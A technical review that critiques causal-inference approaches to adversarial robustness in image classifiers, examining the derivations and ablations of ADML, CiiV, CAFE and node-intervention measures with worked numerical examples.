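The data must contain some variation in treatment that $X$ doesn't explain. If every older patient took the drug and no younger patient did, every $\hat V$ would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. This requirement, called overlap, is a form of the positivity assumption described earlier.

The auxiliary predictions must also be accurate enough, and the usual benchmark is that their typical error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With 10,000 patients, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues warn that many guarantees of this kind of accuracy do not cover machine learning programs with default settings, and that no known method reaches the benchmark for a completely general function of many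 variables. In one of their examples, a study of how online workers respond to pay, reasonable choices of learning program led to substantially different estimates.

Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026) are more pessimistic in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*. They note that the data cannot confirm that the errors are small enough, so a 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Their tests can sometimes detect this problem, but passing a test is not evidence that the interval is reliable. They also proved that, for two of the three statistical quantities they studied, another estimator does essentially as well as the double machine learning estimator in large samples in every case, and strictly better in some.

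These limits concern functions that researchers have to learn from data. For a fixed classifier, the function from perturbed image to output is the network itself and does not have to be learned. Most of these difficulties therefore do not arise in ADML, which also makes the remedy for them much less necessary.

### Treatments that come in doses

A drug dose or a perturbation can take many values, and its effect need not be proportional to its size. Colangelo and Lee (2020), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*, drop the assumption of a constant θ and estimate the whole dose-response curve, $\beta_t = \mathbb{E}[Y(t)]$, the mean outcome if everybody received dose $t$. (Ying-Ying Lee is not the Lee of ADML.) In one of their examples, the dose is time spent in a job training programme and the outcome is how the person then fares in the labour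 market.

Their estimator averages the following expression over everybody in the data:

$$\gamma(t, X_i) + \frac{K_h(T_i - t)}{p(t \mid X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - \gamma(t, X_i)\big).$$

The function $\gamma$ predicts the outcome at dose $t$ for a person with characteristics $X_i$. The rest is a correction based on people whose actual dose was close to $t$. The weight $K_h$ selects those people, and $p(t \mid X_i)$ is the density of dose $t$ among people with the same characteristics, so a person whose dose was unusual for people like them counts for more. The corrections average to zero if $\gamma$ is right, and they repair the error if $\gamma$ is wrong but $p$ is right.

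The effect of a small increase in treatment is the slope of the curve, $\theta_t = \partial\beta_t/\partial t$. Colangelo and Lee approximate this slope by estimating $\beta$ at two nearby doses and dividing the difference in the estimates by the difference in dose.

### How ADML sets up the problem

In ADML, $f$ is the network, $x$ is the clean image, $t$ is its perturbation (δ in the earlier formulas) and $g$ is projected gradient descent. Lee and colleagues restrict the treatment to "worst perturbations", those for which the network misclassifies $x + t$. They do this because adversarial training leaves fewer and fewer perturbations that change the prediction, and including harmless ones would dilute their measure of actual vulnerability.

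This condition selects on the outcome. If the outcome is correctness, every selected image is misclassified under attack, whatever the network, so a network that an attack fools on 1% of images would look the same as one it fools on 99%. The condition also includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Lee and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 16.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.1% under PGD, so roughly a third of the selected images would probably have been misclassified anyway.

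The selection can legitimately be used to measure the severity of successful attacks. With a fixed classifier, one can run the network on the clean and perturbed versions of each selected image and measure how far the probability of the correct class fell. This is sensible to report, but a paper would also have to report how often attacks succeed. However, θ is not the average fall in probability.

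To connect the network with the partially linear model, Lee and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its derivatives there. For a single input it reads

$$f(x+t) = f(x) + f'(x)\,t + \frac{f''(x)}{2}\,t^2 + \dots$$

They collect the powers of $t$ in a list $\bar t$ and the coefficients in θ, and write

$$y = f(x+t) = f(x) + \theta\,\bar t + u, \qquad t = g(x) + v.$$

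This has the same form as the partially linear model, but θ now consists of Taylor coefficients, which differ from image to image. The original model has content because it assumes that a single θ holds for the whole population. In the earlier two-image example, the leading coefficient for the probability of the correct class is about +0.066 for one image and −0.066 for the other. Every smooth function has such an expansion, so writing one down neither assumes nor establishes anything about the network.

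The noise terms are more of a problem, because the model requires $u$ to average zero for any given image and perturbation. If $y$ is the network's own output, then $u$ is always exactly zero and there is nothing to estimate. If $y$ is the true label, coded as 1 for the correct class, then $u$ is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that class. But ADML keeps only images that the network misclassifies. The correct class then has a probability of at most one half, because another class has a higher one, so $u$ is at least 0.5 for every selected image and cannot average zero. Lee and colleagues replace the condition with a milder one, which they interpret as training the network on PGD perturbations. But this training does not make the errors average to zero, as the 48.1% error rate under PGD shows.

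The term $v$ should be the part of the treatment that the image doesn't determine, because double machine learning estimates the effect from that part alone. Once the image, its label and the weights are fixed, only PGD's random starting point can vary. There is little overlap because each image receives roughly the perturbation that the attack computes for it, and the data don't include its outcome under another image's perturbation.

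### The derivative and the estimator

Lee and colleagues define the causal parameter as the slope of the dose-response curve:

$$\theta = \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y \mid do(T = t)\big].$$

Taken literally, θ describes how the average output responds to a small change in a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, whereas PGD computes a separate pattern for each image. The slopes for different images can also cancel, as they do in the two-image example.

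They cite Colangelo and Lee for a method that handles high-dimensional treatments, but that paper allows only the confounders to be high-dimensional. The treatment must have a small, fixed number of dimensions. The weight $K_h$ is useful only if some people received nearly the dose in question. Even if each of the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 perturbation independently had a 50% chance of being close enough to the corresponding component of $t$, the chance of all of them being close enough would be about 1 in $10^{925}$.

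ADML's formula for $\beta_t$, the average output under $do(T=t)$, leaves out the weight:

$$\beta_t = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_t}\Big[f(x+t) + \tfrac{1}{p}\,\big(y - f(x+t)\big)\Big], \qquad p = p(T=t \mid x).$$

$\mathcal{D}_t$ is the part of the data with treatment $t$, whereas Colangelo and Lee average over all the data. This changes the result even in the drug example. The predictions average 144 over the patients who took the drug and 136 over those who did not. Both corrections average zero, so the formula returns the confounded effect, 144 − 136 = +8. Averaging over all 200 patients gives 135 with the drug and 145 without it, so the effect is 135 − 145 = −10, which is correct.

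Differentiating the expression in brackets with respect to $t$, with $y$ and $p$ held constant, gives the published estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_t}\!\left[-\left(\frac{1}{p(T=t \mid x)} - 1\right)\frac{\partial}{\partial t} f(x+t)\right].$$

The gradient at the end shows how fast the network's output changes with each pixel value, and the factor in front gives some images more weight than others. Apart from its sign, which drops out when Lee and colleagues take the magnitude, $\hat\theta$ differs from an average gradient only by that factor. The factor depends on holding $y$ constant, and neither meaning of $y$ justifies the factor. If $y$ is the network's output, then $y - f(x+t)$ is zero at every $t$, so the correction disappears before differentiation and the derivative is the plain average gradient. If $y$ is the label, it is constant because changing the pixels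 doesn't affect it, but then $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(T=t)]$ is the same for every $t$ and the true derivative is zero.

Holding $p$ constant is a separate problem. The density of a perturbation generally changes with the perturbation, and the product rule then adds a term:

$$-\,\frac{y - f(x+t)}{p^2}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}.$$

ADML then replaces $p$ with the network's confidence in the wrong class. With two classes this confidence is $1 - f$, where $f$ is now the probability of the correct class, and $y$ is 1. The correction $(1-f)/p$ is then 1 for every image, and the expression in brackets is $f + 1$. Its derivative is the plain gradient again, because the missing term cancels the factor. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.2, the wrong class 0.8, and the gradient is −3, the published formula gives $-(1/0.8 - 1)(-3) = 0.75$, while the full derivative is −3.

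Statisticians already have an orthogonal formula for an average derivative. In the version that Ahrens and colleagues give, the quantity to average is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\ell(t, X) + \alpha(t, X)\,\big(Y - \ell(t, X)\big), \qquad \alpha(t, X) = -\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p(t \mid X),$$

where $\ell(t, X)$ is the predicted outcome and $t$ is the treatment that each unit actually received. The gradient has a weight of 1. The density affects only the correction, which multiplies the residual, and for a fixed classifier the residual is zero. So the standard formula also reduces to the average gradient, which a researcher can compute directly from the network. It is a better match for an attack than $do(T=t)$, since it takes each image at its own perturbation, but positive and negative slopes can still cancel.

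Units are also a problem, because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the scale of measurement and can exceed 1. Recording colour values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the density of a CIFAR-10 perturbation by $255^{3072}$. Subtracting 1 from the inverse of such a number has no fixed meaning, and the factor changes sign when $p$ passes 1.

### Confidence in place of a density

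Lee and colleagues could not compute $p(T=t \mid x)$, because describing the distribution of successful perturbations would take many unknown parameters. They instead used the network's confidence in the attacked class, meaning the wrong class that the network predicts. In theory this confidence is averaged over perturbations of the same image, but the algorithm uses its value for a single perturbation. They argue that the higher this confidence, the more likely the attack is to find a successful perturbation.

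That may be true as a rough association, but the density describes how the attack selected the perturbation, while the confidence describes the network's response to it and so belongs to the outcome. A medical researcher who made the same substitution would replace an older patient's 80% chance of taking the drug with that patient's blood pressure after taking it. The robustness of double machine learning to errors in its auxiliary functions doesn't help here, because it covers imperfect estimates of the right function, not the use of a different one.

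Confidence does at least lie between 0 and 1, so the weight is never negative.

| Confidence in the wrong class | Weight, $1/p - 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 4 |

With ten classes, the top class has a probability of at least 0.1, so the weight cannot exceed 9. Confident errors get the least weight, although most people would call a network that gives a wrong class 99% probability more vulnerable than one that splits its probability among several classes.

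The gradient makes this stronger. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's probability is $p(1-p)s$, where $s$ is the rate at which the gap between the two class scores changes with the pixels. Multiplying by $(1-p)/p$ gives

$$|\hat\theta| = (1-p)^2\, |s|$$

for a single image. If $s$ stays the same and the confidence in the wrong class rises from 0.5 to 0.99, $|\hat\theta|$ falls by a factor of 2,500. Rescaling the network has a similar effect. Suppose the wrong class leads by 1 on the scale of the scores, so that its confidence is 0.73, and someone multiplies all the scores by 5. No prediction changes, with or without a perturbation, but $|\hat\theta|$ for this image falls by a factor of about 320. A lower θ is therefore weak evidence that one network is less vulnerable than another, a comparison that Lee and colleagues also make.

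θ is better justified as a sensitivity score for ranking the errors of a single network. Lee and colleagues interpret a large value as a sign of an undecided prediction and a steep gradient, and they cite earlier work linking both to lower robustness. An image with both is close to a decision boundary, in the sense that a small change to its pixels would move it across. The score therefore identifies errors that the network almost avoided, and this use requires no causal assumptions.

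### From the estimator to a training loss

Minimising $|\hat\theta|$ directly would be expensive. It has one entry for each combination of output and pixel value, or 30,720 entries for CIFAR-10, and training would need the derivative of each with respect to the weights. Lee and colleagues replace the slope with a difference over the whole perturbation:

$$|\hat\theta| \approx \left|\frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(T=t)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(T=0)]}{t - 0}\right|.$$

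They drop the denominator, on the grounds that the weights affect only the numerator, and then rewrite the numerator as a loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_t}\big[\tau\,L(f(x+t), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[L(f(x), y)\big], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{p} - 1.$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the unperturbed data. The change from slope to difference is arguably an improvement, because the difference is the effect of the perturbation rather than of a tiny addition to it. But the final step, from the difference to the sum of two losses, does not follow. The difference is zero whenever the two outputs agree, even if both are wrong, so a classifier that answers "cat" to everything would minimise it. The sum is better to minimise because it is low only if the network gives the correct class a high probability both with and without the perturbation, but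 that reason is unrelated to θ.

The algorithm starts from a network that has already been through ordinary adversarial training. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 then train for ten more passes through the data, and for each batch of images the program does the following:

1. Run PGD on the images and divide the batch into two halves.
2. On one half, compute the loss of an existing defence, such as adversarial training.
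3. On the other half, keep only the images that the network misclassifies under attack.
4. For each of these, take the confidence in the top class and compute the weight τ.
5. Multiply the loss on the perturbed image by τ and add the loss on the clean version.
6. Add the losses from both halves and update the network's weights.

The program never computes θ. It uses only τ from the derivation, as a rule for deciding which errors training should concentrate on. The weighted loss pushes up the correct class's score more than 300 times as strongly when an image's wrong-class confidence is 0.2 as when it is 0.99.

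This rule has some merit. A small change in the weights can correct an error near the boundary, whereas correcting a confident error may take a large change that spoils other predictions. Some perturbations within the usual budget also confuse people, and a network may gain little from fitting those images. But anyone who uses the network's confidence to decide which cases need a human check would want the confident errors fixed first.

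The program must also treat τ as a constant when it updates the weights, which the printed algorithm does not specify. If the program differentiated through τ, the network could lower its loss by becoming more confident in its mistakes. With two classes, for example, the weighted loss is 0.69 when the network's confidence in the wrong class is 0.5, but only 0.05 when that confidence is 0.99.

Lee and colleagues describe the division of each batch as sample-splitting and say that training satisfies cross-fitting as it goes along. In double machine learning, the model that predicts for one half of the data is trained without that half, but in ADML both halves update the same network. If the split is random, only about one image in 500 would land in the same half on all ten passes, and the network had already been trained on every image before ADML began. ADML also doesn't produce two separate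 estimates of θ to average at the end.

### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation removes parts of a method in turn to see what each contributes. Lee and colleagues ablated the splitting and the choice of perturbations, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset for which they used a budget of 4/255. The last row shows ordinary adversarial training without ADML.

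| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.6% | 54.4% | 34.6% | 32.2% |
| Without splitting | 51.0% | 49.4% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| All perturbations | 49.2% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Only unsuccessful perturbations | 49.1% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Adversarial training alone | 49.5% | 46.3% | 28.8% | 24.6% |

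For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using only successful perturbations adds 6.4 points compared with using all of them. Using all of them does no better than adversarial training alone, so the gain probably does not come from a few more passes through the data. The size of the gain depends partly on the attack. It is 9.1 points under PGD (60.8% against 51.7%), but about 2.7 of those points disappear under the stronger test.

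The selection that makes θ a poor estimand therefore seems useful for training. A measure of vulnerability should include the images that withstand the attack, but training may work better if it concentrates on the ones that don't.

The 4.6 points from splitting are harder to explain. Sample-splitting is meant to remove bias from an estimate of θ, but the program does not estimate θ, so the benefit must come from something else. Splitting changes which images contribute to which loss, which changes the balance between the existing defence and the added loss. It may also stop the network from fitting the same images in two ways at once. An experiment that varied the balance without splitting could distinguish between these explanations.

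Every version of ADML in the table includes the weight τ, the only component that comes from the formula for θ, so the ablation cannot show whether τ helps. A version that keeps the splitting and the selection but sets τ to 1 for every image would test this, and it would be simple to run.

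## Estimates from instrumental variables and internal features

Double machine learning can adjust only for confounders that researchers have recorded, whereas an instrumental variable can account for unrecorded ones. Several groups have used instruments to study or reduce adversarial vulnerability. Another group measured the effects of features inside the network during an attack.

### The conditions on an instrument

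Kim, Lee and Ro, who also proposed ADML, use the economist David Card's study of education and earnings to introduce instruments in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023). People with more education earn more, but ability and family background may affect both. Card's instrument was whether a person lived near a college. As an invented example, suppose people near a college get half a year more education on average and earn $2,000 a year more. If living near a college affects earnings only through education, half a year of education raises annual earnings by $2,000, and a full year raises them by $4,000.

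The calculation depends on three conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument moves the treatment. Living near a college must lead to more education.
- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the confounders. This fails if richer families choose to live near colleges.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. This fails if college towns also have better-paid jobs.

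Data can confirm relevance. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* that the other two conditions are untestable and need support from knowledge of the subject.

Tang and colleagues explain their use of an instrument with a linear example:

$$x = w_{cx}c + w_{rx}r + b, \qquad y = w_{xy}x + w_{cy}c.$$

Here $c$ is the hidden confounder, $r$ is the instrument, and $b$ is everything else that affects $x$. The aim is to learn $w_{xy}$, the effect of $x$ on $y$. Suppose $w_{xy} = 2$, $w_{cy} = 3$ and the other weights are 1, and that $c$, $r$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1. An ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of 3, because $x$ tends to be high when $c$ is high, and $c$ also raises $y$. Tang and colleagues instead change $r$ and divide the resulting change in $y$ by the change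 in $x$. With $c = 1$ and $b = 0$, raising $r$ from 0 to 1 moves $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 5 to 7, so the ratio is 2, which equals $w_{xy}$.

This subtraction compares a unit with itself, so $c$ cancels even if $r$ depends on it. Card had to compare different people, because nobody lives both near a college and far from one, and that is why independence mattered. A classifier can process the same photograph under both values, which avoids the main difficulty that instruments were invented to solve.

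### A mask as the instrument

The defence built on this example is called CiiV, for "causal intervention by instrumental variable". Its instrument is a mask modelled on the human retina, which has more light receptors at its centre than at its edge. For each view of an image, the program does the following:

1. Choose one of nine centres, arranged in a three-by-three grid.
2. Shift the brightness by a random amount, set any negative values to zero, and average three such versions.
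3. Delete pixels at random, with a higher chance of deletion further from the centre.

The program draws the mask without looking at the image, so independence holds. Exclusion also holds in the ordinary sense, since a mask can affect the prediction only through the pixels. Tang and colleagues need something stronger, however. They assume that the causal part of the network's output grows in proportion to the share of the image that the mask leaves visible, because an object becomes easier to recognise as more of its outline appears. The confounding part is supposed to stay the same. Writing $\alpha_r$ for the visible share, $D$ for the causal part and $k$ for the confounding part, the assumption is

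$$Y(x_r) \approx \alpha_r D + k.$$

The proportionality is doubtful because seeing half of a dog is usually enough to identify it. The constant $k$ also conflicts with the method's motivation, which is that fragile patterns are local and collapse under some masks but not others.

CiiV adds a loss to the usual cross-entropy, comparing views of the same image under masks $i$ and $j$:

$$L_{\text{CiiV}} = \sum_{i \ne j} \big\|\alpha_j\, Y(x_i) - \alpha_i\, Y(x_j)\big\|.$$

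Under the assumption, the causal parts cancel, leaving $|\alpha_j - \alpha_i|\,\|k\|$ for each pair. The loss therefore penalises the confounding part with a factor of 0.4 if one mask shows 90% of the image and the other 50%, and with a factor of zero if both show the same share.

The factor is close to zero. Under the published formula for the mask, each of the nine centres leaves about 95% of a CIFAR-10 image visible on average, and the shares differ by only about one percentage point. By Tang and colleagues' model, the loss would then penalise only about 1% of the confounding part. The loss mostly penalises any difference between the network's features, taken just before the final classification step, on two random views of the same image. Training for this consistency may well make a network more robust, but it needs neither an instrument nor the assumption about visible area.

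### When augmentation can act as an instrument

Masking images during training is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Akbar and colleagues studied when augmentation can reduce confounding. They consider alterations that leave the true outcome function unchanged, such as rotating a photograph of a cat. Training on such copies is equivalent to a soft intervention on the process that generates the images, because the altered data have the distribution that this intervention would produce.

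The random settings of the augmentation, such as the angle of rotation, then satisfy the three conditions above. But they need not satisfy a fourth condition, which most accounts leave implicit, that the instrument must predict the outcome. The angle of rotation does not predict whether the picture shows a cat in the way that living near a college predicts earnings, so there is no change in the outcome to divide by the change in the treatment. Akbar and colleagues call such variables "IV-like" and show that they cannot identify a causal effect in general, although they may reduce the bias in estimating it.

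For example, suppose $y = x_1 + c$ and $x_2 = c + n$, where $x_1$, $c$ and $n$ are independent with variance 1 and $c$ is unobserved. Changing $x_2$ does not affect $y$, so its correct weight is 0. The augmentation adds noise with variance 2 to $x_2$ and does not change $y$.

| Method | Estimated weight on $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.50 |
| Ordinary regression on augmented data | 0.25 |
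| IV-like regression on augmented data | 0.04 |
| Correct weight | 0 |

The noise makes $x_2$ less predictive of $c$, so the regression gives it less weight. A pure instrumental regression would set the weight on $x_2$ to zero but leave the weight on $x_1$ undetermined, because the noise never changes $x_1$. Akbar and colleagues therefore add the ordinary prediction error as a second term, here with a weight of 0.1, to determine the weight on $x_1$.

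If the noise had gone into a third variable unrelated to $c$, the weight on $x_2$ would have stayed at 0.50. Akbar and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models with Gaussian variables, augmentation never increases the confounding bias and reduces it only if it disturbs the spurious features. They support this with simulations and with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label in training and has the opposite correlation in testing. Small random changes to hue, brightness and position substantially improved the results.

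This creates a problem for CiiV whether the outcome is the true label or the network's prediction. The mask does not change the true label, so in that case it is at best IV-like. It can change the network's prediction, but a fixed network's prediction has no confounder to remove. The most defensible claim is the weaker one that training may teach the network to rely less on fragile patterns, if those patterns are spurious and the masks or brightness changes disturb them. Nobody has shown that fragile patterns in ordinary photographs are spurious.

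In the linear Gaussian setting, Akbar and colleagues' combined method is also equivalent to training against the worst augmentation within a set. Adversarial training does something similar with pixel perturbations that leave the label unchanged. On this reasoning, there is about as much reason to call adversarial training a causal intervention as there is to call CiiV one.

### CiiV's accuracy

Tang and colleagues compared CiiV with adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The table gives results from 2021 with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of larger photographs.

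| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 23.05% | 8.73% |
| Adversarial training | 83.94% | 43.18% | 20.04% | 13.52% |
| Both together | 81.35% | 54.21% | 32.01% | 19.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods are tied on robust accuracy, differing by 5 images out of 10,000. CiiV has higher clean accuracy and never trains on attacked images. It is ahead on CIFAR-100 and behind on mini-ImageNet. Combining the two methods works much better than using either alone, which suggests that they work differently.

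An ablation on CIFAR-100 tests the augmentation with and without the CiiV loss. With the augmentation alone, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.32%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. Adding the loss raised it to 23.05% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.88% to 58.88%. The augmentation therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the robust accuracy. The ablation does not include a version with the loss in which every mask has the same visible share, which would have tested the assumption about area directly.

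Most of the augmentation's benefit probably comes from the random brightness. Tang and colleagues tried one alternative mask that, by its printed formula, would keep more than 99% of the pixels, and CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack fell only to 41.05%. Using one random-brightness version of each image instead of averaging three raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 57.25%, and averaging five lowered it to 37.87%.

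This may be because training on noisier images makes the network more robust, or because the noise makes the attack less effective, since each gradient the attacker computes applies to only one random draw. A fair test would average the gradients over many draws before each step, and Tang and colleagues do not report one. They do show that accuracy under PGD levels off after about 100 steps, and in that test adversarial training was more robust than CiiV alone. This gives some reason to suspect that the tie under AutoAttack overstates CiiV's robustness.

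Hua and colleagues later tested CiiV on other networks. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older design, CiiV reached 33.62% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 61.20% for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CiiV reached 26.33% in the same setting and 18.34% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. These results are all less favourable than the original ones, but they are not a strict replication, because the networks differ and there is no AutoAttack figure for adversarial training.

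Their comparison also has problems. The 61.20% is surprisingly high for AlexNet, given that the larger network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under 20 steps. Another network in the comparison, trained against a single-step attack, classified attacked images slightly better than clean ones (86.32% against 85.49%), which usually means the attack has stopped working properly. Hua and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, which adds random noise to the network's internal features and uses that noise as the instrument. It reached 28.7% under AutoAttack in the AlexNet test. They use the same linear equations as Tang and colleagues, and list this as a shortcoming because neural networks are highly nonlinear.

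### Attacked features as treatment and instrument

Kim, Lee and Ro look for "causal features" inside adversarially trained networks, meaning features that lead to the correct class in spite of an attack. They work with the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which they call the features. For a natural image these are $F_{\text{nat}}$, and for its attacked version $F_{\text{adv}}$. The treatment and the instrument are

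$$T = F_{\text{adv}}, \qquad Z = F_{\text{adv}} - F_{\text{nat}}.$$

The confounders are unknown causes that might produce misleading associations between attacked images and their labels.

The estimation method is a game between two functions, which is easiest to follow in the education example. The first function, $h$, predicts earnings from education. If $h$ is the true effect, its errors should average zero both among people who live near a college and among people who live far from one. The second function, $g$, looks for any pattern in the instrument that the errors still follow, and $h$ then changes to remove it:

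$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - h(T))\cdot g(Z)\big].$$

The average of errors multiplied by a function of the instrument is called a moment.

For images, nobody can observe the causal features, so there is no $Y$ to compare with $h(T)$. Kim and colleagues instead use the label. Both functions produce a change to the natural features, and the rest of the network turns the changed features into class probabilities. If $p_h$ and $p_g$ are the resulting probabilities of the correct class, the moment for one image is

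$$(0 - \log p_h)\,\log p_g.$$

The zero is the logarithm of 1, the ideal probability. With the signs as printed, $h$ could lower the moment by making the correct class less likely, because the first factor is never negative and the second is never positive. In the reported results, $h$ makes the correct class more likely, so the code presumably uses a different sign. In that case, $g$ learns to produce harmful changes, and $h$ learns to turn them into changes that give the correct class.

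This is supervised training with an adversary, and it lacks the averaging step that removes confounding. In Card's study, many people share the same value of the instrument, and their unrecorded differences average out. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, each value of $Z$ goes with only one treatment, so they drop the average, and the confounders no longer cancel.

They evaluate $h$ by adding $h(Z)$ to the natural features and measuring the accuracy of the rest of the network. They state that this robust accuracy replaces the average treatment effect, but such an effect is the difference between two accuracies, and the robust accuracy is only one of them.

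They compare $h$ only with the attacked features, and it gives much higher accuracy. This is a weak test, because the natural features are part of the input. If $h$ always returned zero, the accuracy would equal the clean accuracy, which for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is 78.5%, compared with 44.8% from the attacked features. The correction therefore shows that $h$ has learned something useful only if it raises accuracy above the clean accuracy.

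### Checks of the three conditions

Kim and colleagues test their instrument on three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits.

As evidence of relevance, they report correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between $Z$ and $T$. This condition holds almost by construction, since $T$ is the sum of $Z$ and the natural features.

To support independence, they argue that adversarial training makes networks robust to the changes in $Z$, and they cite the accuracy from attacked features, such as 44.8% for VGG-16. That accuracy is not evidence about whether the instrument is related to the confounders. The instrument very probably is related to them, because the attack depends on the image and its label, as the shift of $-0.6y$ did in the earlier two-image example.

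To test exclusion, they feed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network. Accuracy is 0.0% for all nine combinations of network and dataset, and they conclude that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an input with no information about the label would give about 10% accuracy, or about 1,000 correct answers on 10,000 test images. Chance would essentially never reduce that number to almost none. The network can avoid the correct class this consistently only if $Z$ contains information about which class is correct, as one would expect, because the attack pushes the features away from that class.

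Even an accuracy of 10% in this test would not have established exclusion. A valid instrument should predict the outcome, because it affects the treatment and the treatment affects the outcome. Exclusion requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment, and the accuracy from $Z$ alone cannot show whether it does.

### What the causal features add to training

The function $h$ requires both the natural image and the attacked one. A deployed classifier receives only one image, with no indication of whether it has been altered, so $h$ cannot serve as a defence by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore use $h$ during training, in a method called CAFE. For each image, CAFE finds a small perturbation that makes the network's output match the output from the corrected features. It then extends the loss of an existing defence with a term that pulls the output on the attacked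 image towards that target.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, before and after adding CAFE. HELP is the most robust of the five defences they tried.

| | Adversarial training | With CAFE | HELP | With CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.7% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 46.2% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 45.6% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |

Adding CAFE raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 45 combinations of defence, network and dataset, by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Clean accuracy usually fell, in one case by 2.6 points. CAFE is therefore a useful addition to these defences, but the gains do not show that the instrument is valid. A training target that gives the correct class a higher probability could help even if the instrument is invalid, much as a student network benefits from a good teacher's outputs.

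### The effect of an internal node

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, apply the do-operator inside the network. They insert an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a layer's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each of these numbers is a node, which they hope will correspond to a recognisable concept. The effect of setting a node to the value $v$ is

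$$P(\text{output} \mid do(\text{node} = v),\, e) - P(\text{output} \mid e),$$

where $e$ stands for the other conditions at the time. The expected causal effect is the average of this difference over the node's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. In the experiments, the intervention is to "zero out" nodes.

The main experiment uses ChestX-ray14, a collection of chest X-rays labelled with up to 14 diseases, and a 121-layer network that diagnoses those diseases. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of one node on normal images, images with a random 10% of their area masked, and images under four attacks.

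| Condition of the image | Expected causal effect of node 7, layer 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | $1.38 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| 10% masked at random | $-1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | $-5.61 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| PGD | $-3.96 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Basic iterative method | $4.34 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Saliency-map attack (few pixels, large changes) | $7.75 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Every attack made the node's effect at least 170 times smaller. The attacks could make changes of up to 0.3, which is almost ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The node's effect also shrank on ImageNet and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

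These figures describe the effect of the node while an attack is in progress, not the effect of the attack. Write $Y(n, a)$ for the output, where $n$ is 1 if the node is zeroed and $a$ is 1 if the image is attacked. The attack's own effect is the average of $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$. The change in Yang and colleagues' measure is the average of

$$\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] - \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big],$$

which statisticians call an interaction. It shows how much the attack alters the effect of something else.

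The two can come apart completely. Suppose the output is the probability of the correct diagnosis.

| | Node left alone | Node zeroed | Effect of zeroing the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| Attack A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Attacks A and B both reduce the node's effect from 0.01 to 0, but A ruins the diagnosis while B does no harm. An attack could also ruin the diagnosis through other nodes and leave this node's effect at 0.01.

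The X-ray results cannot show whether the measure tracks the damage done by the attacks in practice, because Yang and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy under attack. They also give no margins of error, so the differences between attacks, and even the signs of such small numbers, may be noise.

Yang and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect adversarial examples, a task for which *CausAdv* (2024) also proposes a causal method. The measure suits detection better than estimating harm, because a detector needs only a reliable difference between normal and attacked images. But in the X-ray experiment, two of the four attacks reduced the node's effect less than random masking did. A detector that relied only on a large drop in this effect would therefore also flag images with missing parts.

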